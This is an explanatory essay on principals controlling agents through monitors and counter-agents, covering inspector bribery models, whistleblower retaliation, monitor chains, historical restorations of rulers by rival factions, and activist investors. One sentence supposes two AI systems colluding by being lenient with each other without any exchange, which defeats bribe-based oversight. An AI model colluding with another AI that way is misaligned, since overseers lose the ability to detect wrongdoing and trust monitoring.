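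Ortner and Chassang show that the agency can deter dumping with a lower average premium by making inspectors' pay unpredictable. Suppose it pays the £160,000 premium to 40% of inspectors and nothing extra to the rest, and factories cannot tell which inspectors are which. A token bribe then works 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time the factory pays £100,000, so its expected loss is £40,000, which cancels its gain from dumping. A bribe large enough to satisfy any inspector would also cost £40,000 and cancel the gain. The average premium is now £64,000. If the agency spreads the premiums optimally over a continuous range, the average falls to about £37,400.

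Ortner and Chassang compare the well-paid inspectors to undercover police. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Even a contractor who knew that most inspectors were corruptible could not be sure that a particular inspector was.

Random pay can backfire when inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose a bribe would tempt 16% of inspectors if all earned the same premium. If the agency cuts the premium for half of them and raises it for the rest, the same bribe might tempt 36% of the worse-paid inspectors and 4% of the better-paid ones, or 20% overall. Ortner and Chassang prove that equal pay is best if the share of inspectors who would accept rises at an increasing rate as the bribe grows, and random pay is best if it rises at a decreasing rate.

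The agency is unlikely to know which case it is in, and it cannot find out by counting reports before and after a change in pay, because fewer reports could mean less dumping or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing inspectors who are already on different pay. The agency can use their reporting rates to calculate how many reports another mix of pay would produce if factories kept behaving as they do now. If that number is higher than the current number, a small move towards that mix will reduce crime, because more inspectors will refuse the bribes that factories currently offer.

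### Threats against whistleblowers

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that a principal who responds too closely to complaints will stop receiving them. Suppose the principal investigates only when someone complains, and a corrupt official has one subordinate who knows what he does. The official threatens to ruin her career if an investigation ever begins. She stays silent, so no investigation begins and he never has to carry out the threat. Threatening her may therefore be cheaper for him than bribing her.

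Their solution is for the principal to investigate sometimes when nobody has complained. An investigation then no longer proves that the subordinate talked, so the official must either carry out a threat that would hurt him too, against someone who kept quiet, or give up threatening her. In one of their numerical examples, the official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if he is investigated while corrupt, so a 50% chance of investigation after a complaint is enough to deter him. Their formulas then imply that the principal should investigate about 5% of the time when she has received no complaint. Investigating every complaint would deter him no better, and the principal would have to investigate more often when there is no complaint, because the subordinate's protection depends on the ratio between the two rates.

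Threats also make silence hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a finding that 99.1% of feedback on the auction site eBay was positive, and blame retaliation for making the ratings almost uninformative. They advise giving witnesses enough cover that they start to complain, then raising both rates of investigation in proportion. This keeps the witnesses' cover the same, so changes in the number of complaints put limits on the amount of corruption. But more cover also protects people who accuse honest officials out of malice.

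### Long chains of monitors

Hurwicz suggested that a few guards might be enough if they monitored one another in a circle. With three guards, the first guards the treasure, the second checks the first, the third checks the second, and the first also checks the third. Strulovici objects that this arrangement looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who checks him. He therefore examines a chain in which each monitor is checked by someone new, and finds that it breaks down even if only neighbours in the chain can make deals.

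Suppose a monitor earns £100 for exposing the person before him in the chain. To stop him from inventing accusations, the principal has to fine him if the next monitor catches him doing so. If the next monitor always investigates but discovers a false accusation only half the time, the fine must be at least £200. A monitor who faces a £200 fine will pay up to £200 for silence, so the next monitor must earn at least £200 for exposing him. That reward requires a fine of at least £400 for false accusations at the next level, and so on. After ten steps the reward exceeds £100,000.

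Few cases would ever get that far, but the honesty of the earlier monitors depends on what would happen if they did. Once the principal can't provide the next reward, the monitor who would have received it has no reason to investigate honestly. The previous monitor can then make accusations without risk, and the failure spreads back to the start of the chain. Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and no monitor has ethical motives, truthful monitoring free of collusion requires unlimited rewards or punishments.

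One monitor who could not be bribed would stop the escalation, because nobody would have to outbid anyone trying to bribe him. Strulovici takes his result as evidence of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. A principal with limited means may do better looking for one person like Hurwicz's intervenors than adding more layers of supervision.

An overseer may not need an ethical monitor if the evidence is plentiful. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) considers facts that people learn only through investigators who have no ethical motive and can easily manipulate what they find. Whether a society can learn the truth depends on how much evidence is available. Strulovici contrasts scientific evidence, which anyone can reproduce by repeating the experiment, with the limited evidence left by a crime. A long computation is like the experiment, since any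 computer with enough power can run it again.

### The power to pay and to keep promises

In most of these models, the principal controls the payments and can commit to them in advance, but keeping the commitment is often against her interest later. The hotel owner gains nothing that day by paying the supervisor after he has inspected the rooms. Similarly, once factories believe that some inspectors earn a large premium, the agency would save money by paying it to none of them. Ortner and Chassang suggest that the agency fix its total budget first, so that underpaying one inspector only leaves more for the others.

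Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume less about money. Their principal cannot precisely control how much an investigation harms the official or the witness, since courts may fail to act and whistleblower protections may not work. She must still commit to how often she will investigate, including how often she will investigate officials nobody has accused. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest she could scramble some of the witnesses' answers as she collects them, so that she never knows which complaints are real and cannot go back on the policy.

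The bribery models also treat collusion as a trade in which each side gives something up. If two AI systems were lenient with each other without exchanging anything, the principal would have no bribe to outbid.

A principal who has lost real authority may not be able to pay or punish anyone. For example, a deposed king can promise land to the nobles who fight for him, but he cannot hand it over until they have won, and by then he may depend on them too much to refuse if they demand more.

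## Rulers restored to power by rival factions

A ruler who has lost power to someone stronger rarely has his own army, so he has to borrow one. In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli considered borrowed troops the most dangerous kind, because "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive".

Machiavelli compared borrowed armies with mercenaries. A prince hires mercenaries himself and chooses their commander, who needs time to gain enough authority over them to do harm. An army lent by another ruler arrives united and already obeys someone else. An emperor of Constantinople brought ten thousand Turks into Greece to fight his neighbours, and they refused to leave when the war ended. Pope Julius II borrowed Spanish troops to take Ferrara and escaped the consequences by luck. The enemy routed the Spaniards at Ravenna, but the Swiss then unexpectedly drove out the enemy,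 so Julius fell under the control of neither the enemy nor the Spaniards.

Machiavelli advised princes to restore their own military competence by raising soldiers from among their subjects. He praised Cesare Borgia for moving from French troops to hired captains and then to his own men. He also described how France lost this ability. Charles VII built up a national infantry, but his son abolished it and hired Swiss soldiers, until the French no longer believed they could win without them. Machiavelli thought a wise prince would rather lose with his own forces than win with someone else's. But his advice to raise troops is of little use to a ruler who has already lost power and is in exile, or to a boy whose guardians control the treasury.

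The seven cases below were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they cannot be used to estimate how often rulers succeed in regaining power with a rival faction's help. In some cases, relatives or courtiers recruited help for a ruler who was too young or too ill to do it. In most, the hardest problem was dismissing the helper afterwards.

| Ruler | Who held real power | Whom the ruler's side recruited | Who governed five years later |
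|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Daigo, Japan, 1333 | The Hōjō regents | Ashikaga Takauji and other warriors | Takauji |
| Emperor Shao, China, 189 | Palace eunuchs and the emperor's uncle, He Jin, in rivalry | Dong Zhuo, a frontier general | Dong Zhuo's former officers |
| Henry VI, England, 1470 | Edward IV | The Earl of Warwick | Edward IV |
| Meiji, Japan, 1868 | The Tokugawa shogunate | The Satsuma and Chōshū domains | Leaders from the domains and the court |
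| Edward III, England, 1330 | Roger Mortimer and Queen Isabella | William Montagu and a few knights | Edward III |
| Charles II, England, 1660 | Parliament and the army | General George Monck | Charles II, with Parliament |
| Louis XIII, France, 1617 | Concini and the queen mother | Charles de Luynes | Louis XIII |

### Go-Daigo and Ashikaga Takauji

In early fourteenth-century Japan, the emperor reigned in Kyoto, but a warrior government at Kamakura, the shogunate, held most of the power. The shogun was its nominal head, and the Hōjō family ruled as his regents. By 1333 the Hōjō held 36 of the country's 68 provincial military governorships, according to *Japan after the Mongol Wars*, in the third volume of *The Cambridge History of Japan*. Yet the head of the family, Takatoki, had lost control to his steward, Nagasaki Takasuke. In 1330 Takatoki ordered two of the family's vassals to murder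 the steward, but the plot was discovered and Takatoki had to pretend he knew nothing of it.

Go-Daigo became emperor in 1318 on terms set by the shogunate, which had been making two branches of the imperial family take turns on the throne. He could reign for at most ten years, and none of his children could succeed him. He took personal charge of the court's government in 1321 and began taxing Kyoto's sake brewers the next year, but he had no army. To get one, he put two of his sons at the head of the Tendai Buddhist clergy, whose main monastery had armed monks, and his associates approached discontented warriors. The shogunate uncovered one plot in 1324 and another in 1331. It then captured Go-Daigo, exiled him to the island of Oki and enthroned Kōgon, from the rival branch.

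Go-Daigo's son Prince Morinaga kept the revolt going with the help of local warriors such as Kusunoki Masashige, who held a mountain castle by throwing rocks and branches at the troops below. Go-Daigo escaped from Oki early in 1333. The following month his supporters fought their way into Kyoto, but they could not hold it.

The shogunate sent a large army to save Kyoto, with Ashikaga Takauji as one of its commanders. Takauji was married to the regent's sister, but he thought his own family superior to the Hōjō and resented taking their orders. He was already in touch with Go-Daigo, and on the way he received a written commission that made his defection lawful. He declared his revolt in the fourth month and took Kyoto early in the fifth. By the 21st of that month, another eastern warrior, Nitta Yoshisada, had captured Kamakura, ending the Hōjō government.

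Go-Daigo intended to rule in person, with warriors ranking no higher than court nobles. He gave Takauji court rank, land, two provincial governorships and the right to use a character from the emperor's name. Takauji wanted to be shogun, which would have let him set up a new warrior government. Go-Daigo refused and gave the title to his sons.

He was less generous to the other warriors. The *Taiheiki*, a chronicle of the period, describes nobles and court officials receiving the governorships of more than fifty provinces, and the *Cambridge History* finds good evidence for this. The emperor had so many courtiers to reward that he ran out of land and offices for the men who had fought. Akamatsu Norimura, who had led the first advance on Kyoto, received the military governorship of his home province but then lost it.

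Takauji, meanwhile, had set up his own office to run Kyoto, modelled on the Hōjō headquarters he had just destroyed. He claimed the right, as the winning general, to give his followers confiscated land and appoint them to posts. He took no position in the emperor's new government and kept his own office open. Warriors who wanted a reward could therefore ask either the emperor's government or Takauji, who shared their interests. Takauji was gaining control over land grants in practice, although Go-Daigo still had the formal authority to make them.

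In 1335 remnants of the Hōjō recaptured Kamakura. Takauji marched there without the emperor's orders, defeated them, and stayed, issuing land grants as though he were already shogun. Go-Daigo declared him an enemy of the throne and turned to other commanders, including Nitta Yoshisada and Kitabatake Akiie. Setting one warrior against another worked for a short time. Takauji fought his way into Kyoto early in 1336, but the emperor's forces drove him out after four days, and he retreated to Kyushu in the far west.

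On the way he recruited supporters by promising them provinces he did not yet control, including the whole island of Shikoku for one allied family. He also obtained a commission against Nitta from Kōgon, the emperor whom Go-Daigo had removed, so his followers were fighting for one emperor against another and were no longer simply rebels.

The chronicles disagree about when Takauji received Kōgon's edict. The *Taiheiki* dates it to the fifth month, after he had won over Kyushu. *Baishōron*, Uyenaka and Conlan's edition of a shorter chronicle, shows that it reached him in the middle of the second month, before the decisive battle there. The shorter chronicle favours Takauji, but a letter he wrote at the time and a call to arms from two days later confirm the date it gives. He therefore had a rival emperor's backing while he was still a fugitive, and could use it to raise the army that brought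 him back.

That army defeated Go-Daigo's forces at Minatogawa in the fifth month. Takauji entered Kyoto with Kōgon's brother, whom he installed as Emperor Kōmyō, and in 1338 he finally became shogun. Go-Daigo fled to the mountains of Yoshino, where he set up a second court. He died there in 1339, and the war between the two courts went on until 1392.

Historians disagree about whether Go-Daigo could have done better. The *Cambridge History* calls his plan bold and his execution of it inept and prejudiced. But it also describes a conflict that perhaps no skill could have resolved, between courtiers who hoped he would restore their income from the land and local warriors who were fighting to keep that income. Sather (2016), in *A Critique by Any Other Name*, blames both an inefficient, autocratic government and warriors whose demands kept changing. Even Kitabatake Chikafusa, who supported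 Go-Daigo in exile, thought the emperor's appointments and rewards had been capricious.

Goble's *Kenmu* portrays Go-Daigo as a bold revolutionary who knew the regions of Japan unusually well and turned events to his advantage. Goble rejects the common view that his regime was a doomed attempt to prop up the old aristocracy. If Goble is right, even an able ruler can recruit a counter-agent, overthrow his agent and still lose control of what follows.

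Takauji needed an emperor because only an emperor could appoint a shogun. Sather (2022) explains in *A Failure of Vision* that warriors could not claim descent from the gods, so they had to rule by controlling the authority of someone who could. Go-Daigo might have had a hold over Takauji if he had been the only possible emperor, but the rival branch of the family was ready to supply another. The new emperor, Kōmyō, had very little power but a secure position. Takauji built him a palace and guaranteed his branch's income.

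Takauji then had to worry about his own agents. He depended heavily on provincial military governors. Around 1350 he went to war with his brother Tadayoshi, who had run the civil side of the government. At different times each brother made peace with Go-Daigo's successors in Yoshino to gain an advantage. Tadayoshi died in captivity in 1352, probably poisoned on Takauji's orders.

### Dong Zhuo and the Earl of Warwick

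When Emperor Ling of China died in May 189, his son Liu Bian, known as Emperor Shao, took the throne at about 13. His mother, the empress dowager, acted as regent, and her half-brother He Jin commanded the army. Their rivals for power were the palace eunuchs, who controlled access to the imperial family. He Jin wanted to destroy the eunuchs, but the empress dowager would not agree. To put pressure on her, he summoned generals from the provinces with their troops, among them Dong Zhuo, who had already disobeyed a court order to give up his command.

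He Jin had soldiers in the capital and arguably did not need more. Chen Lin, one of his staff, warned him that once several armies had gathered, the strongest would take charge. The eunuchs learned of the plan and killed He Jin on 22 September. His officers then stormed the palace and massacred them. Dong Zhuo arrived to find both sides leaderless and took over He Jin's troops. He then persuaded an officer named Lü Bu to murder another of the summoned generals, and absorbed that general's men too. On 28 September, he deposed the boy emperor and enthroned his younger half-brother.

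A minister later used He Jin's method against Dong Zhuo by recruiting Lü Bu, who killed him in 192. This did not free the new emperor, because Dong Zhuo's officers seized the capital within weeks and still held the emperor in 194.

Henry VI of England was even less able to control a helper. He suffered a mental collapse in 1453 and lost his throne in 1461 to Edward IV, whose chief supporters included the Earl of Warwick. Warwick later quarrelled with Edward and fled to France. There, in 1470, he made an alliance with Henry's queen, Margaret, and agreed that his daughter would marry her son. Warwick invaded England that autumn and Edward fled abroad. Warwick then released Henry from the Tower of London and governed in his name.

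The restoration lasted about six months. Warwick had returned partly with the help of the king of France, who wanted English help against Burgundy, so the Duke of Burgundy had a reason to help Edward. Edward's brother Clarence had joined Warwick hoping to become king, but he went back to Edward because the bargain with Margaret put her son ahead of him. Warwick died in battle in April 1471. Margaret's son died in another battle in May, and Henry died in the Tower soon afterwards, probably on Edward's orders. Henry's fate fits the first half of Machiavelli's warning, since his helper lost. If Warwick had won, Henry would probably have remained a figurehead.

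### The Meiji Restoration

On 3 January 1868, troops from Satsuma and allied domains seized the gates of the imperial palace in Kyoto, and the court announced that the emperor had resumed governing Japan. The last shogun had formally handed back his authority two months earlier, but he had expected to keep a leading role. His opponents defeated his forces in a civil war that ended in 1869.

The emperor, Meiji, was 15. Court nobles such as Iwakura Tomomi had worked with samurai from Satsuma and Chōshū to bring down the shogunate, and had obtained a secret order in the emperor's name to attack the shogun. Historians widely doubt that he approved it. The counter-agents here largely recruited themselves and used the principal's name.

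The new government avoided Go-Daigo's mistake of leaving military power and land in the hands of those who had won the war. It abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873. These reforms gave the throne troops and revenue that no rival lord could match. When former samurai of Satsuma rebelled in 1877, the conscript army defeated them. But Iwakura and leaders from the victorious domains, such as Ōkubo Toshimichi and Kido Takayoshi, controlled the troops and the revenue. They governed, and the emperor's role was mostly to consent. Historians still debate how much influence he gained as he grew older.

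A ruler does not necessarily control the government's army and treasury. Institutions meant to secure that control can also be under the ruler's authority in name only.

### Edward III and Charles II

Edward III became king of England in 1327, aged 14, after his mother Isabella and her ally Roger Mortimer invaded with an army from the Low Countries and overthrew his father. Mortimer controlled the government, including the letters sent in the king's name. Edward secretly wrote to the pope that letters carrying his real wishes would contain the words "Pater Sancte", Latin for "Holy Father", in his own handwriting. Only two of his companions knew of the arrangement. One of them, William Montagu, later led the plot against Mortimer.

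In October 1330 Montagu and about two dozen men entered Nottingham Castle at night through an underground passage and seized Mortimer. Edward, then 17, announced that he would now govern for himself, and Parliament condemned Mortimer to death the following month. Montagu received lands worth about £1,000 a year and later an earldom. He stayed loyal, but he had little opportunity to do otherwise. His men were enough to arrest one unpopular nobleman in his sleeping quarters, but they could not have held the country against its king. Edward ruled until his death in 1377.

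General Monck, who could have been far more dangerous to Charles II, helped restore him to the throne. Charles had lived in exile for most of the time since Parliament executed his father in 1649. By late 1659, the republic's army and Parliament were fighting over who should govern. Monck, who commanded the army in Scotland, marched south at the start of 1660 with several thousand soldiers and occupied London. He let back into Parliament the members whom the army had excluded in 1648, and they called an election. The new Parliament invited Charles to return, and he did so in May.

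Charles had brought no army with him, and for some months Monck's soldiers were the strongest force in the country. Historians disagree about when Monck decided to restore the monarchy, and some suspect he did not commit until quite late. Charles made the decision easier by promising, on Monck's advice, pardons and the soldiers' unpaid wages, with the details left to Parliament. Charles made Monck a duke and kept him as head of the army, but Parliament raised taxes to pay off the regiments, and nearly all of them had gone by early 1661.

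Charles regained less power than his father had claimed. He could not tax without Parliament, and the income it voted him, nominally £1.2 million a year, fell short of that. Within those limits he had real authority. He chose his ministers, and in 1667 he dismissed the Earl of Clarendon, who had been his chief adviser since Charles's exile.

### Louis XIII and Luynes

Louis XIII of France came of age in 1614, but his mother, Marie de' Medici, continued to govern with her favourite, Concino Concini. Louis most trusted Charles de Luynes, who looked after his hunting birds. The two of them and a few others arranged for the captain of the king's bodyguard to arrest Concini on 24 April 1617. The captain's men shot Concini dead at the entrance to the Louvre. Louis, who was 15, sent his mother away from Paris and recalled his father's old ministers.

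Luynes received much of Concini's property, then a dukedom, and in 1621 the highest military office in France. The Duke of Bouillon is said to have remarked that the tavern was the same and only the sign had changed. Earlier historians tended to agree with him and treat Louis as a weak boy who exchanged one master for another. More recent historians give the king a larger part, both in planning the coup and in the decisions that followed.

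The two views are hard to test because Luynes died of fever in December 1621. Five years after the coup, Louis was leading his army against Protestant rebels with no dominant minister beside him. The king could always have taken back the troops and money Luynes commanded. But he had willingly let Luynes decide a great deal, and nobody knows whether Louis would have dismissed him.

### What separated the outcomes

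The size and obedience of the helper's force after the victory fit the outcomes of these cases better than whether the ruler had troops of his own at the start. Edward III had a couple of dozen men and Charles II had almost none, yet both kept their power. He Jin had a large force, and his side lost everything. Among the helpers, Montagu and Luynes had no armies. Monck had one, but Parliament soon disbanded most of it. Dong Zhuo and Takauji kept theirs and added to them. This supports Machiavelli's reasoning about armies that obey someone else, though not his claim that they always harm the ruler who calls them in.

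Revenue mattered largely because it determined whom the soldiers looked to for their reward. Edward and Louis each removed one powerful figure and took over a working treasury. Go-Daigo had much confiscated land to distribute, but he gave too much of it to courtiers, and Takauji won the warriors' support from him by offering them provinces he had not yet conquered.

Other allies helped most when they had their own reasons to keep the helper in check. Nitta Yoshisada was Takauji's rival and fought him hard, but if the emperor had won through Nitta, he would have owed his throne to another general. Charles was lucky that the English Parliament did not want another military government and could raise the money to send the soldiers home.

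A capable ruler probably has a better chance, since Henry VI and the young Emperor Shao could hardly have controlled any helper. Go-Daigo was capable, at least as Goble describes him, but that was not enough. Age explains little, because Meiji and Louis XIII were both 15 when their supporters acted.

A helper who could not take the throne himself could often put someone else on it. Takauji and Dong Zhuo both did so, and Warwick helped put two kings on the English throne. But Edward III and Charles II kept their thrones, even though Edward had a younger brother and Charles had two. A spare heir was a serious threat only when the helper also had the force to install him.

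These conditions are hard to separate with seven cases, partly because the rulers did not choose them freely. Mortimer and Concini could be removed by surprise, so a small group of trusted men was enough. The Hōjō had governors and garrisons across Japan, so Go-Daigo needed an army to defeat them. A more entrenched agent requires a more powerful counter-agent, who will usually be harder to dismiss.

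These helpers were also all human, so they needed followers who might desert them, and they could die. Dong Zhuo, Warwick and Luynes all died within five years of their success, which gave others a chance to recover power where a longer-lived helper might never have allowed one.

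## Shareholders who rely on activist investors

An activist investor buys a minority stake in a company and presses its managers to change, for example, the strategy, the chief executive or how much cash it pays shareholders. Shareholders who back an activist take a smaller risk than a king who borrows an army, because the activist typically sells its stake within a year or two and usually owns less than a tenth of the company, so it needs other shareholders' votes to win. But the people whose savings are invested in the company rarely cast those votes themselves.

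### From savers to managers

A person saving for retirement usually pays into a pension fund or a mutual fund, which pools many people's money and buys shares in hundreds of companies. The fund votes to elect each company's directors, who appoint and supervise the managers. The saver is the principal at the start of this chain. The fund, the directors and the managers are all agents, and the saver sees very little of what any of them does.

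In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American companies whose shareholders were too small and scattered to supervise the managers. Gilson and Gordon (2013), in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*, point out that this is no longer true, because by 2011 institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned more than 70% of the shares in the thousand largest American public companies. A few dozen fund managers could replace a bad board far more easily than millions of small shareholders, but they hardly ever try.

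Most funds have little to gain by trying to improve the companies they own. Suppose a $10 billion fund has a $300 million stake in a company worth $6 billion. Its staff find a way to make the company worth 10% more, and spend several million dollars persuading the managers to adopt it. Shareholders gain $600 million in total, but the fund gains $30 million, or 0.3% of its assets. Competing funds that own the same shares also gain, without spending anything. Savers choose between funds by comparing their returns, so the fund that did the work may look slightly worse than its rivals. A fund that thinks a company is badly run usually does better to sell its shares.

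Gilson and Gordon call such funds "rationally reticent". The funds vote on other people's proposals, often against the managers, but seldom make their own. From 2007 to 2009, mutual funds put only 84 proposals to the shareholders of some 3,000 American companies, and 67 of these concerned social or environmental issues. In 2004 and 2005, when others proposed electing every director each year, which makes a board easier to replace, mutual funds voted in favour about 90% of the time.

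The activist does the work that the funds avoid by studying one company closely, buying a stake and presenting a plan. The funds then decide whether to support the plan. The managers argue back, so the funds hear from two opposed advocates, rather like the town council in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Gilson and Gordon consider this division of labour more efficient than trying to make the funds supervise companies actively, as British and European regulators have attempted.

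Most of these activists are hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people. Hedge fund managers typically charge 2% of assets each year and keep 20% of profits, and they can put much of the money into a few companies. American law restricts mutual funds from charging such fees and from concentrating their investments this way.

### How a campaign runs

An activist begins by buying shares quietly. Once it owns more than 5% of an American company and wants to influence how the company is run, it must disclose its stake and intentions in a public filing called a Schedule 13D. Since 2024 it has had five business days to file, down from ten days. The share price usually jumps when the filing appears, so the activist makes much of its profit on shares it bought earlier.

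It then asks the managers to adopt its plan. If they refuse, it can demand seats on the board and name its own candidates. As a last resort, it can start a proxy fight for the shareholders' votes. Most shareholders do not attend the meeting and instead give someone else a "proxy" to vote for them. Gilson and Gordon report figures from Nickolay Gantchev's study of 1,164 campaigns between 2000 and 2007.

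| Stage | Average cost to the activist | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating over demands | $2.9 million | 7% |
| Seeking seats on the board | $1.8 million | 39% |
| Proxy fight | $5.9 million | 57% |

Only 7% of the campaigns reached a proxy fight. Activists who expect to lose tend to give up early, which helps explain why the success rate rises. A campaign with all three stages costs about $10.7 million, so an activist with 8% of a $1 billion company needs the share price to rise by more than 13% to recover its costs. The other shareholders receive 92% of any gain without paying for the campaign. Gantchev estimates that campaign costs reduce activists' average returns by about two thirds.

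The hedge fund Pirate Capital's campaign against James River Coal shows the usual course of a hostile campaign. In November 2005 Pirate disclosed a 7.9% stake in the company. The following February it wrote to the board that the senior managers were "simply not up to the task" and demanded that the directors consider a sale. From April it also demanded seats on the board. The two sides settled in August 2006. Three of Pirate's representatives became directors, and Pirate withdrew the proposals it had planned to put to the shareholders.

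### Whether shareholders gain

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance*, assembled the first large set of such campaigns, covering 236 hedge funds and 882 target companies from 2001 to 2006. They measured each target's abnormal return, the part of its share price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. This return averaged 7% to 8% over the 20 trading days before and after the filing, and the shares did not lose the gain over the following year. The gain was largest, at about 8.5%, when the activist wanted the company sold. Attempts to change only the company's governance, for instance by making its board more independent, had no statistically clear effect on the price.

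The activists achieved at least part of their aims in about two thirds of cases, and were openly hostile in fewer than a third. In the year after a filing, average chief executive pay fell by about $1 million, and the share of chief executives who left rose by almost 10 percentage points compared with similar companies.

Corporate lawyers objected that the damage would appear later, after the activist had sold its shares. Martin Lipton, whose law firm defends companies against activists, challenged researchers to look beyond the first two years. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) followed about 2,000 interventions, made from 1994 to 2007, for five years each. It found no sign of the predicted decline, even after hostile campaigns or ones that cut long-term investment. Three to five years later, the targets' market value was higher relative to their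 assets than at the start. Their shares also did not do badly in the three years after an activist's stake fell below 5%.

These averages count every company equally, which can be misleading. Suppose an activist raises the value of a $20 million company by 30% and lowers the value of a $2 billion company by 1%. The average return is 14.5%, but shareholders as a group have lost $14 million. deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions*, found a similar pattern in 1,964 interventions from 1994 to 2011. The smallest fifth of the targets, worth $22 million on average, accounted for the long-term gains. The rest returned an average of −1.6% after two years, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The long-term gain also disappeared when deHaan and colleagues weighted companies by size.

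DeHaan and colleagues also questioned the evidence that targets become more profitable. A company whose profits have just slumped may recover without help, so comparing it with one whose profits were steady is unfair. When they compared each target with a company that had similar profitability and a similar recent trend in profits, they found no improvement. Nearly all the long-term gains in share value came from the 19% of targets that another company later bought. They also found no evidence of harm to shareholders.

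Later studies with more data have not settled the argument. Brav, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Governance by Persuasion*, extended the record to 4,657 campaigns from 1994 to 2018 and again found an initial gain that did not later reverse. Their review of the research is favourable overall, citing better productivity and innovation. Edward Swanson and Glen Young studied 4,870 campaigns and also found better share returns and stronger companies over the long term, according to IR Magazine. But Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, accounted for how activists choose their targets and found no evidence of improved performance or significant long-term returns. Payouts to shareholders rose, while investment and employment fell.

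Activists do not choose companies at random, so it is hard to separate the changes they cause from the changes they correctly predict. Even Brav, Jiang and Li accept that the usual comparisons probably mix the two. In *Power Tussle*, Li, Saffi and Yang (2026) found that European companies were 21% more likely to become targets when large short sellers, who profit if a share price falls, had bet against them. Activists seem to use such bets as information, which suggests that part of their skill is noticing which companies are already in trouble.

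The studies agree more closely on whether activists can influence managers than on whether shareholders profit. Activists clearly can make managers pay out more cash, sell the company or leave, although they own too little to force any of this alone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they give shareholders, who have the formal right to elect the board, some real authority. The financial benefit to an ordinary saver is less certain. A typical index fund holds companies in proportion to their size, so its savers have very little money in the tiny companies where deHaan and colleagues found the gains.

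### Costs that fall on other people

In *The Wolf at the Door*, Coffee and Palia (2015) are mainly concerned that activism leads companies to borrow more, pay out more to shareholders and spend less on research. They reject the charge that activists push up a share price and sell before it collapses, but argue that a rise in the price does not prove that a company has become more efficient. Investors may expect a buyer to offer a high price for the company, or the gain may have come at the expense of lenders and employees.

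The evidence on whether lenders lose is mixed. Coffee (2017), in *The Agency Cost of Activism*, cites a study by April Klein and Emanuel Zur in which the targets' bonds lost 3.9% around the time of the filing and another 4.5% over the following year. But Brav and colleagues found in 2008 that targets with no long-term debt did slightly better than the others, and those companies' gains cannot have come from long-term lenders. The 2022 review by Brav and colleagues concludes that most employees do not suffer but do not share in the gains.

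Coffee and Palia also argue that studying only the targeted companies misses much of the effect, because other companies may cut research to avoid becoming targets. Bebchuk and colleagues think some cuts are healthy, since managers tend to invest too much. Coffee and Palia reply that this view is out of date because companies now pay managers differently. The research that Brav, Jiang and Li review finds that competitors of targeted companies do change their policies, but that these competitors' performance improves.

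These harms, if real, fall largely on people other than the shareholders who called in the activist, so a counter-agent can serve its principal well and still harm others.

### Settlements that replace the vote

In Gilson and Gordon's account, the funds protect savers from a bad activist by voting against it. In practice, companies often settle with activists before the funds can vote. Coffee, Jackson and colleagues (2019) report in *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* that 95% of the 131 board seats activists won in 2016 came from private settlements. In 2014, proxy fights had produced 34% of the seats.

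Both sides have reasons to settle. A chief executive who loses a proxy fight will probably lose the job, and a fight takes much of the managers' time. The activist saves the cost of the last and most expensive stage and avoids the risk of losing. In 2016, activists won only 38% of the contests that went to a vote. The board can usually settle by adding one or two seats and appointing the activist's candidates to them, without a shareholder vote.

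Columbia Business School summarises research showing that companies and activists often settle very close to the annual meeting, and that the agreements deal mainly with board seats rather than the changes the activist ultimately wants. The researchers suggest that vague terms let the two sides work out the real issues later and help managers save face. Coffee's simpler explanation is that directors cannot legally sign away their judgement about how to run the company. In either case, shareholders learn who is joining the board but not necessarily what the new directors intend to do.

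In return, the activist usually agrees not to start a proxy fight or buy more than a set number of shares for a time, and often agrees not to criticise the managers in public. The shareholders' counter-agent has then agreed to stop contesting the agent, on terms the shareholders had no say in. This gives both sides an opportunity to trade away the shareholders' interests, though it is not necessarily collusion, since the new directors may press for everything the activist promised.

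In 2014 the hedge fund Third Point sought three seats on the board of Sotheby's, the auction house. Just before the vote, Sotheby's gave the fund all three seats and $10 million towards its expenses. Sotheby's had spent only $5.7 million opposing the campaign, and Coffee asks whether the company received anything in return for such a generous payment. Such large payments are rare, though, and he judges that private payments to activists have been fairly modest.

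Coffee, Jackson and colleagues studied 475 settlement agreements from 2000 to 2015 and found a less visible benefit. They measured information leakage, the tendency of a share price to move in the direction of a company's news before the company announces it. After an activist's nominees joined a board, leakage rose by 25 to 27 percentage points compared with similar companies. Nearly all the increase occurred where a nominee worked for the hedge fund, and it was concentrated where the agreement did not restrict information sharing. About 70% of nominee groups included a hedge fund employee, and most agreements did not restrict information sharing.

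The most likely explanation is that someone was trading on what the directors had learned. Coffee and colleagues do not say who, or whether it was illegal. Other shareholders bear the cost, because dealers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices when they fear that a customer knows more than they do. Investors seem to have noticed the problem. Share prices rose by 4.2% on average when a settlement added only outsiders to the board, but by about 2% when it added a hedge fund employee.

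Coffee and colleagues suggest that profits from inside information may also help pay for activism. If so, stricter confidentiality rules would protect shareholders but leave them with fewer activists to choose from. The rules might also discourage some campaigns that were not worth running.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, have complained that settlements exclude them. Early in 2018 they held 18.4% of the shares of America's 500 leading companies, far more than most activists own in their targets. Bebchuk and three co-authors found that directors appointed through settlements received no fewer votes when they later stood for election, which suggests that shareholders were fairly content. Coffee replies that their data end in 2011, several years before the big funds began to complain.

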